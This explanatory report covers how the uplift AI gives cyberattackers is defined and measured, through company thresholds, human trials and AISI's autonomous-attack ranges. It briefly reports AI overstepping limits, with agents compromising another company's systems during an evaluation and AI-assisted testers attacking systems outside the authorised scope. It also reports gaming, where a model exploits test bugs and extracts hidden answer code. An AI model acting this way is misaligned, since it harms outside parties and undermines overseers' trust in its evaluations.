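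Developers use both comparisons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the additional harm from misuse against a baseline without generative AI. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, however, it may also consider what other public models can do. Google reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own model probably adds little risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a similar "marginal risk analysis", but the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

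The marginal comparison alone can miss a large cumulative increase. If five successive releases each add 4 percentage points to attackers' success rate, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 20 points. A fixed baseline captures the total but becomes harder to reconstruct as fewer attackers work without AI.

SaferAI's baseline shows the difficulty. It allows only AI that is too weak to solve even the easiest task in the benchmarks that Murray and colleagues use, but much of the data comes from the two or three years before the study, when chatbots were already common. Murray and colleagues reply that the models of the time could do little. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Because that score is above zero, the baseline may include a little help from AI, in which case the risk models would slightly understate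 uplift.

The baseline for uplift must also specify the defenses the attacker faces. If defenders use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, an attacker without AI will succeed less often than before. An attacker with AI might then do no better than in 2021 and still have considerable uplift, because the same attacker would now do worse without AI.

### Cases that test the definition

A model's uplift should be measured against everything the attacker would otherwise use. If a model gives a novice something that a search engine or an existing toolkit would have supplied, comparing that novice with one who has nothing overstates the uplift, because every attacker has some resources. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly describes controlled trials as comparing AI with existing tools or other resources, such as search engines. However, novices would not always find what is available to them.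 If only one novice in ten would have located and understood the toolkit, a model that gives it to all ten provides real uplift without offering any new information.

AI can also make an expert faster without raising their success rate. Suppose a specialist completes 95 per cent of jobs with or without AI, but AI cuts the time per job from ten days to two. The difference in success rates is zero, but the ratio of times is five. Over a year of 250 working days, the specialist could attempt 125 jobs instead of 25 if nothing else limited the work, which is a large uplift in volume. Speed can also decide whether an attack succeeds. If a victim installs a patch after a week, an exploit that takes ten days to write will be too late, but one that takes two days can still be used.

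The definition still applies when a model carries out a whole attack from a single request, but everyone who can access the model and type the request then has about the same success rate, regardless of skill. Uplift is therefore greatest for the least capable attackers, and for a complete novice it nearly equals the model's autonomous capability. The important questions are then how many people would make the request, how much each run costs and whether the safeguards block it.

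The definition of uplift fails when no person is making the request. OpenAI reports that in 2026, AI agents working on a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. There was no attacker whose results could be compared with and without AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats harmful actions by the model itself as a separate route to harm from misuse by people.

### Thresholds in company policies

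AI companies have written these ideas into policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly take two forms. The first covers models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The second covers systems that can carry out entire attacks without human involvement, so it tests autonomous capability more than uplift.

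OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, both of which are mainly about automation. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of the following:

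- find and build working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still applied these definitions in September.

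Neither threshold specifies an attacker or a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more exact. It compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For cyber, a 2021 baseline appears only in the test OpenAI uses to decide which kinds of risk to track. That test requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not cause it at that scale, at that cost or when used by that attacker.

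OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, does mention an attacker. Its Tier 2 repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". In Tier 1, the lowest, a model may offer no more than publicly available resources do, or may materially assist operations that use known methods. Tier 3 is almost identical to Critical. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much broader definition of severe harm, which includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

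Google has one main cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not specify an attacker, although its equivalent threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to people with low to medium resources. Because the cyber threshold depends on expected harm, a small improvement for many attackers could in principle count as much as a large one for a few. Google also sets an earlier "alert threshold" to warn that a model may soon reach the main one.

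Anthropic's policy no longer has a cyber threshold. The version that took effect in July 2026 covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. In January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the company still listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", without specifying an attacker or a baseline. In its current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team and the baseline is the same team in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic may still be assessing cyber risk, since it deals with some legal requirements in other documents.

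The table compares these thresholds with two others that the Forum reports, from Amazon and Microsoft.

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical | None named | None in the thresholds; tools of about 2021 in the test for tracking a risk |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | None stated |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | None named | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |
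| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber operations | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | None stated |

Amazon's threshold comes closest to the definition of uplift, since it names both an attacker and a baseline. But even Amazon requires only "material" uplift and gives no figure. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave each developer to decide how much uplift is too much, which makes companies hard to compare. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to disprove than a prediction of a tenfold one.

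The Forum also points out that the policies generally pay little attention to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though they may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft's policy partly covers them, since its highest threshold includes a model that enables an expert, well-resourced attacker to develop new and effective strategies against well-protected targets.

### The European code of practice

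According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats cyber offence as one of four "systemic" risks. The other three are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

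OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its safety framework under the code, defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. A model could create that risk by significantly lowering barriers to entry for attackers or by significantly increasing the impact of cyber operations, for example through automated vulnerability discovery or attacks on a larger scale. Lower barriers mainly concern less capable attackers, while greater impact could involve attackers at any level, including states. The definition therefore covers efficacy, volume and target uplift, but "lowering" and "increasing" both depend on a starting point that OpenAI does not specify. OpenAI measures the risk using its own tiers.

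### What developers report about their 2026 models

OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyber in February 2026. It sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High too. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first at that level, with a *Safety overview* (2026).

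The decision rested on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working exploits for them. These results are strong evidence of autonomous capability, but they don't measure uplift, because OpenAI did not report how the same attackers would have done without Astra. The Critical threshold does not require that comparison. Some of the published results came from a version with special access for security work, which ordinary users don't get. OpenAI judged the public release acceptable because of its safeguards. The Critical label therefore describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and the uplift available to an ordinary subscriber should be smaller.

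Google has reported a lower level for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of its current models. According to an extract from the company's model card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the alert threshold for cyber but did not provide the uplift required for the main threshold. OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can automate and Google's on how much harm its help would add, so the same model could cross one and fall short of the other. Google's result therefore does not establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro was less capable than the OpenAI models rated High.

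## Trials with human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people an AI model, withhold it from another and compare how they do on the same task. A randomised controlled trial assigns people to the groups at random, so the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The results also reflect user behaviour that a test of the model alone leaves out, such as asking vague questions, ignoring good advice or giving up when the model refuses to help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that the usual safety tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming, rarely measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with conventional tools.

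Few trials with human participants deal with cyberattacks. Their results look inconsistent, and much of the inconsistency probably comes from changes in the AI and in how people used it.

### Meta's study of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early study at Meta, tested whether the company's open-weight model Llama 3 405B helped 62 employees break into practice machines. Half of the volunteers were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking one machine with only a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and the model, which ran in a chat window without safeguards. The researchers divided each attack into four phases, from surveying the network to gaining full control, and counted how many phases each person completed.

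The 31 novices completed 39 of a possible 124 phases (about 31 per cent) in the hour with the model and 32 (about 26 per cent) in the hour without it, a relative increase of 22 per cent. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a third of the time for the novices (p = 0.34) and about three quarters of the time for the experts (p = 0.75). No novice completed all four phases in either hour. Most of the novices still felt that the model had helped them, while most of the experts thought it had made little difference or got in the way.

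Wan and colleagues varied which machine came first, but everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Practice from the first hour could therefore have improved the results with AI, while other factors, such as a session running into someone's next meeting, could have made them worse. More volunteers would not have fixed this weakness in the design. The researchers concluded that they could have detected only a large effect.

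### The trial commissioned by AISI

AISI later commissioned RAND to run a larger trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). From September 2025 to January 2026, the trial tested 157 people below the level of an expert attacker, because there was little evidence about how much AI helps such people. Half of the participants could use AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. Each person worked under only one condition, so the benefit of practice could not be mistaken for uplift.

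The participants included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on three "attack chains", each of which required them to carry out an operation from start to finish. Together, the chains covered network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Participants with AI used it as a chatbot. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial therefore compared the leading chatbots of 2025 with no AI, and its headline results do not isolate what any one model added.

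| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues found that differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. The speed figures leave out participants who failed, so they may understate the benefit to weaker novices.

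Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. In their view, AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their work evenly at every step. Early help produces few extra completed attacks if people then get stuck at a harder step. It could still matter to defenders, because more people would get past the point where they would once have given up. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend, among other things, that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

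Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial measured what people gained from models with safeguards, whereas Meta's volunteers had a model without them. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, a study of the most a model can contribute may need to give participants a version without safeguards. A study of what the public would gain from a commercial product should keep the safeguards on.

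### What an insignificant result can rule out

A difference is statistically insignificant when chance could plausibly have produced it even if AI had no effect. This means the evidence for an effect is weak, which can happen in a small trial even when the real effect is large.

An invented breakdown of the 157 participants shows how uncertain the 18-point figure could be. If they split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have about 39 people. If 20 per cent of the novices without AI and 38 per cent of those with AI completed the easiest chain, the measured uplift would be 18 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the novices' success rate.

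A trial would have to be much bigger to have a good chance of settling the matter. Researchers would need about 100 novices with AI and 100 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true increase from 20 to 38 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. For an increase from 20 to 25 per cent, they would need roughly 1,100 in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the smaller group size from about 100 to about 170. It also recommends giving more weight to the size of an effect and its confidence interval than to whether it passes the threshold.

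The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, and under similar assumptions the confidence interval for the 13-point difference would run from about −17 to 43. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more, and it cannot settle the wider dispute over whether AI levels out differences in skill.

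The trial can rule out very large effects on the easiest chain, because a rise in completion from 20 to 80 per cent with AI would almost certainly have been visible even in groups of this size. Almost everyone failed the harder chains. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the true success rate among similar people is probably below 4 per cent. The chatbots of 2025 therefore did not turn most people into capable attackers in a working day.

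But a small success rate can still matter when there are many attackers. The trial could easily have missed a twentyfold increase in the success rate, from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million attackers at the lowest capability level, and 2 per cent of them would be 20,000. This only illustrates the scale, because the participants were not a random sample of those attackers, but it shows why "no significant uplift" is a poor reason to feel reassured about novices.

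### The same challenges, given to agents

In June 2026, less than a month after the trial's results came out, RAND published a re-test of the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run software, with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

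The re-test shows that the obstacle on the harder chains was temporary, and lay either in the models of 2025 or in how people used them. The trial's results alone could suggest that these chains demand skills that AI cannot supply to an untrained person. With an agent, a novice who can start it might go from almost no chance of success on them to a very good one. The trial remains good evidence about people who consulted a chatbot in late 2025, but it is a bad guide to what someone with an agent could do a few months later.

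The re-test, however, had no novice participants and no control group. Researchers at RAND operated the agent, and they knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise when a process had hung. A novice might fail to install the agent, misread an error or give up after a refusal. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can explain the steps. They therefore measured something close to potential uplift, and the realised uplift could be much lower.

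The low cost and short times come with other qualifications. One model built on progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. Nobody was trying to detect or stop the intrusions, and AI may be helping defenders too. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges may be close to saturation, meaning too easy to measure further progress, and they point to a similar trend in AISI's tests of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. They still consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon.

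The re-test used newer models than the trial, and it ran them as agents instead of having them answer a person's questions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a university hacking competition, helps to separate the effects of these two changes. The researchers gave 41 competitors an AI assistant that offered three Claude models, and recorded how they used it over 24 hours. The researchers also ran agents on the same 17 challenges with the same three models. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

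With the same choice of models, an agent working alone did better than most teams of people with an assistant. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people writing poor instructions and leaving out information the model needed. Competitors with more experience of using AI for security problems succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks they took to the assistant, against 27 per cent for those with less. The less experienced group accounted for 91 per cent of the cases in which safeguards interfered, so refusals may have most hindered the people who had the most to gain.

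The choice of model also mattered. The same agent scored 4,900 points with its best model and only 1,100 with its weakest. Both changes therefore probably contributed to RAND's very different results in 2025 and 2026. The competition study has its own limits, since it had no group without AI and most of the competitors were undergraduates. Some complete beginners did well by asking the assistant to explain what they didn't understand, and one solved several challenges that they said they couldn't have solved otherwise.

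### Competition teams with and without AI

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges held in November 2025, provides a much larger comparison. Human teams competed against teams that used AI agents under human supervision. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the organiser, Hack The Box, compares the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate, then averaged the ratios.

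| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams' |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25 per cent | 2.84 times |
| Top 10 per cent | 2.3 times |
| Top 5 per cent | 1.69 times |

The teams were self-selected, so these figures do not measure uplift as a randomised trial would. People who can connect an AI agent to a competition platform and supervise it for three days may well be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human teams (517 of 958) solved nothing, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of only 1.7. A large part of the headline figure therefore comes from teams that solved nothing. AI might have helped some of them to get started, as it did the novices in RAND's trial, but many may have been casual entrants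 who lost interest.

The gap narrows among better teams, which fits the idea that AI helps weaker people more. A simpler explanation is that teams that already solve most of the challenges have little room to improve. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. If Hack The Box took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, the last row of the table is based on only about six AI teams.

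Hack The Box also has an interest in the result, because it sells cybersecurity training and advises security managers in the report to spend more on training staff to work with AI. The company reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast overall, based on median times, and 4.1 times as fast among the top 5 per cent. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, an account of the same competition, states that among all teams that solved something, AI teams were slightly slower on average. The two accounts might both be right, because a few very slow AI teams could raise the mean without affecting the median, but the overall speed figure still deserves little weight.

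### A controlled study of penetration testing

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the use of an AI agent in a randomised trial. They matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (the authorised simulation of attacks), and randomly chose one member of each pair who could use AI. Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network, which had an exposed outer part and internal systems that an outsider could not reach directly. The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it would carry out authorised work without frequent refusals.

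Participants reported the weaknesses they had demonstrated. Experts checked each report and gave every valid finding between one and eight points based on its severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| People with a finding on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

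In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. The rate of reaching the internal network was 15 per cent without AI and 65 per cent with it, an uplift of 50 percentage points, or a ratio of 4.3.

This study had about a quarter as many participants as RAND's trial but a much clearer result. The effect was larger, probably in part because participants had an agent that could act on the network. Matching participants by experience also removed some of the variation that can hide an effect, and a score that adds up many findings carries more information than a record of whether someone completed a whole chain. Any future trial could use such a score. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating measurement on the bottleneck tasks where a little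 help could quickly produce more successful attacks.

Skill still mattered even with AI available. The highest score in the study, 158, belonged to someone working without AI, while the best score with it was 135. Participants with AI tended to follow the same routes. Twelve of the 13 who got into the internal network used the same entry point, and nobody with AI succeeded by a route that two people without it had found.

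Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It produced 22 valid findings and scored 76 points, more than the average person with AI, but it never got into the internal network. They take this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either can alone. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run of the agent. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get in, and if the agent alone had their 65 per cent chance of success, a single run would still fail about one time in three.

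Some of these results apply less to attackers than to legitimate testers. People with AI made 505 attempts to test systems outside the authorised scope, compared with eight by people without it. That is a serious fault in a legitimate tester, but a criminal has no authorised scope to respect, although careless activity might make an intrusion easier to detect. Experts also rejected about a quarter of the findings submitted by people with AI, which is mostly a problem for someone who must write an accurate report. The study used a single network and one AI configuration, so a stronger model or a better-defended network could produce a very different result.

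### Why trials are hard to run and go out of date

Even in a well-designed trial, the participants are not attackers. They usually work for a few hours on a legal task that someone else chose. Real attackers may have weeks, and can ask for help on criminal forums or switch to an easier target, so a trial could understate what attackers achieve. It could also overstate this, because participants face no risk of arrest and often no active defender.

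Participants' skill with the AI is another source of error. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* often found that people used AI less than researchers expected, though some relied on it too much. Participants may not know, for instance, that a chatbot can interpret an uploaded image. Most interviewees thought that studies designed to find a model's maximum effect should train participants or recruit people who already knew the tools. Training brings the result closer to potential uplift but makes the participants less like ordinary novices.

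Control groups without AI are becoming harder to maintain. Someone assigned to work without AI may open a chatbot anyway, which would make the measured uplift too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this among the main threats to such studies and advises researchers to monitor compliance. A LessWrong post titled *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, mostly in China, and found that 159 had used AI tools for that work in the previous year. People who normally depend on AI may perform worse without it than people who never had it, which would inflate the measured uplift.

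That survey also shows that a trial's choice of tool can become unrepresentative. Only 8.8 per cent of the AI users relied mainly on a chatbot, the form of AI that RAND's participants had used. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of this kind and identified shared task libraries and versioned test infrastructure as emerging solutions. Both would make it easier to repeat a study when the models change.

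RAND's re-test was a quicker version of the same idea. A full trial takes months to recruit for, run and analyse, while an agent can attempt the old challenges in an afternoon. If the agent solves challenges that participants could not, the earlier result no longer describes what is possible with AI. Researchers would still need to test novices to find out how many could use the agent successfully.

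## Tests of models working without human help

Much of the evidence on frontier AI and cyberattacks comes from tests like RAND's re-test, in which researchers give a model a target and a goal and let it work alone. These tests measure autonomous capability rather than uplift. They are easy to repeat with every new model and can reveal an ability before any attacker has learned to use it.

Three main kinds of test measure what models can do without human help. A graded task set contains separate exercises sorted by difficulty, and the result is the share that the model completes. A time horizon converts such results into a task length, measured by how long a human expert would need. A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills over all the steps of an attack. AISI has published results from all three.

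### Graded task sets

AISI's cyber tasks test skills such as finding vulnerabilities in code. They are sorted into four levels, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task calls for less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically calls for more than ten years. AISI generally runs each model ten times on each task.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and half of the time in 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks. In AISI's tests of spring 2026, as reported by gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4 per cent.

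The levels describe how hard a task is for people. A model that completes expert-level tasks may still lack some of what a person learns in ten years, because whoever writes an exercise has already chosen a system worth attacking and made sure that the exercise can be solved. On a real network, the attacker has to work out which systems are worth attacking and whether there is a way in.

Task sets also stop being informative once models complete nearly every task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, compares the model OpenAI released in September 2026 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

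| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The older model already scored 94 per cent in the first row, leaving only six points to gain, so that row cannot show how far GPT-6 Astra has moved ahead. The last row is more informative because it shows that the newer model was no better at avoiding detection, which matters a great deal against a company with a security team.

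A perfect score may also depend on the age of the tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, points out that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included discussion of the older ones. If it did, the perfect score overstates how well the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about. But attackers mostly use published flaws, so an ability limited to those would still be useful to them.

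### Time horizons

Success rates from different task sets are hard to compare because each set has its own mix of easy and hard tasks. A time horizon puts tasks on a common scale based on how long they take people. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Researchers record how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results:

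probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the probability of success is 0.8, and it is always shorter than h. For example, if h is one hour and β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes, so the same model may be described as a "one-hour model" or a "15-minute model".

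AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The newer estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared.

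Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It describes its fitted curve as an imperfect model of past results, not a forecast.

The overall trend is well supported. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate software engineering tests. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Researchers can't find the task length at which a model starts to fail if it hardly ever fails, so these results give a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do but very little idea of the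 upper limit.

AISI also deliberately limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a small unit of text that a model reads or writes). The fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, and without it the recent ones succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A real attacker would have no reason to observe the limit, so the published horizons understate what a determined user could get from the same model.

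Cheating by models also complicates the results. METR (2026) found that its software horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to exploit bugs in the test environment or break the rules of a task. It detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Cheating is harder to distinguish from legitimate attacks in cyber tests, because a real attacker would also use a route that the designer overlooked. But a flaw in the marking software would not exist on a real target, so a model that succeeds by exploiting one has not shown that it can break into anything else.

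### The first complete attacks on AISI's ranges

AISI tests models on two small simulated networks that have no active defenders. The Last Ones is a company network with a 32-step attack, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. The model starts with access to the network in both, so these tests don't show whether it can break in from outside.

In its study of the two ranges, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

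The same study also tested models with larger token budgets, which let them use more computing power at run time. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. The relationship was roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For example, if a model completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million, it would need about a billion to reach 20.

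This matters for weaker attackers because someone without the technical skill to improve the agent in other ways could still pay for a longer run. However, each further improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, and a newer model is usually a cheaper way to get the same result.

At the time of the study, no model had completed either range. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts according to gentic.news. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, or two of ten according to an earlier account.

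Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to rank models. A model that succeeds six times out of ten could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, and a model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version of Mythos Preview may be better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of attack, but these results alone do not establish it.

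AI models have also done better in newer tests on industrial systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, a model starting from a foothold at the edge of the network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cyber defence products, and its scenarios may have been easier than Cooling Tower, so the two sets of results do not form a trend. However, the Booz Allen results make it unsafe to rely on the poor industrial scores of early 2026.

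### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it, so a model's success there did not show whether it could break into a network designed to keep attackers out. To test this, AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, the NCSC reviewed its security design, and the work took five months. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route.

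AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models tested solved the range in every completed run. The times and costs below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which summarises AISI's technical report.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
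| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solve | No solve |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Building a network is a different job from breaking into it, so the headlines that compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range do not show how a human attacker would have done.

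Twelve successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than three or six in ten. They are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 per cent or higher under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is less conclusive, because AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

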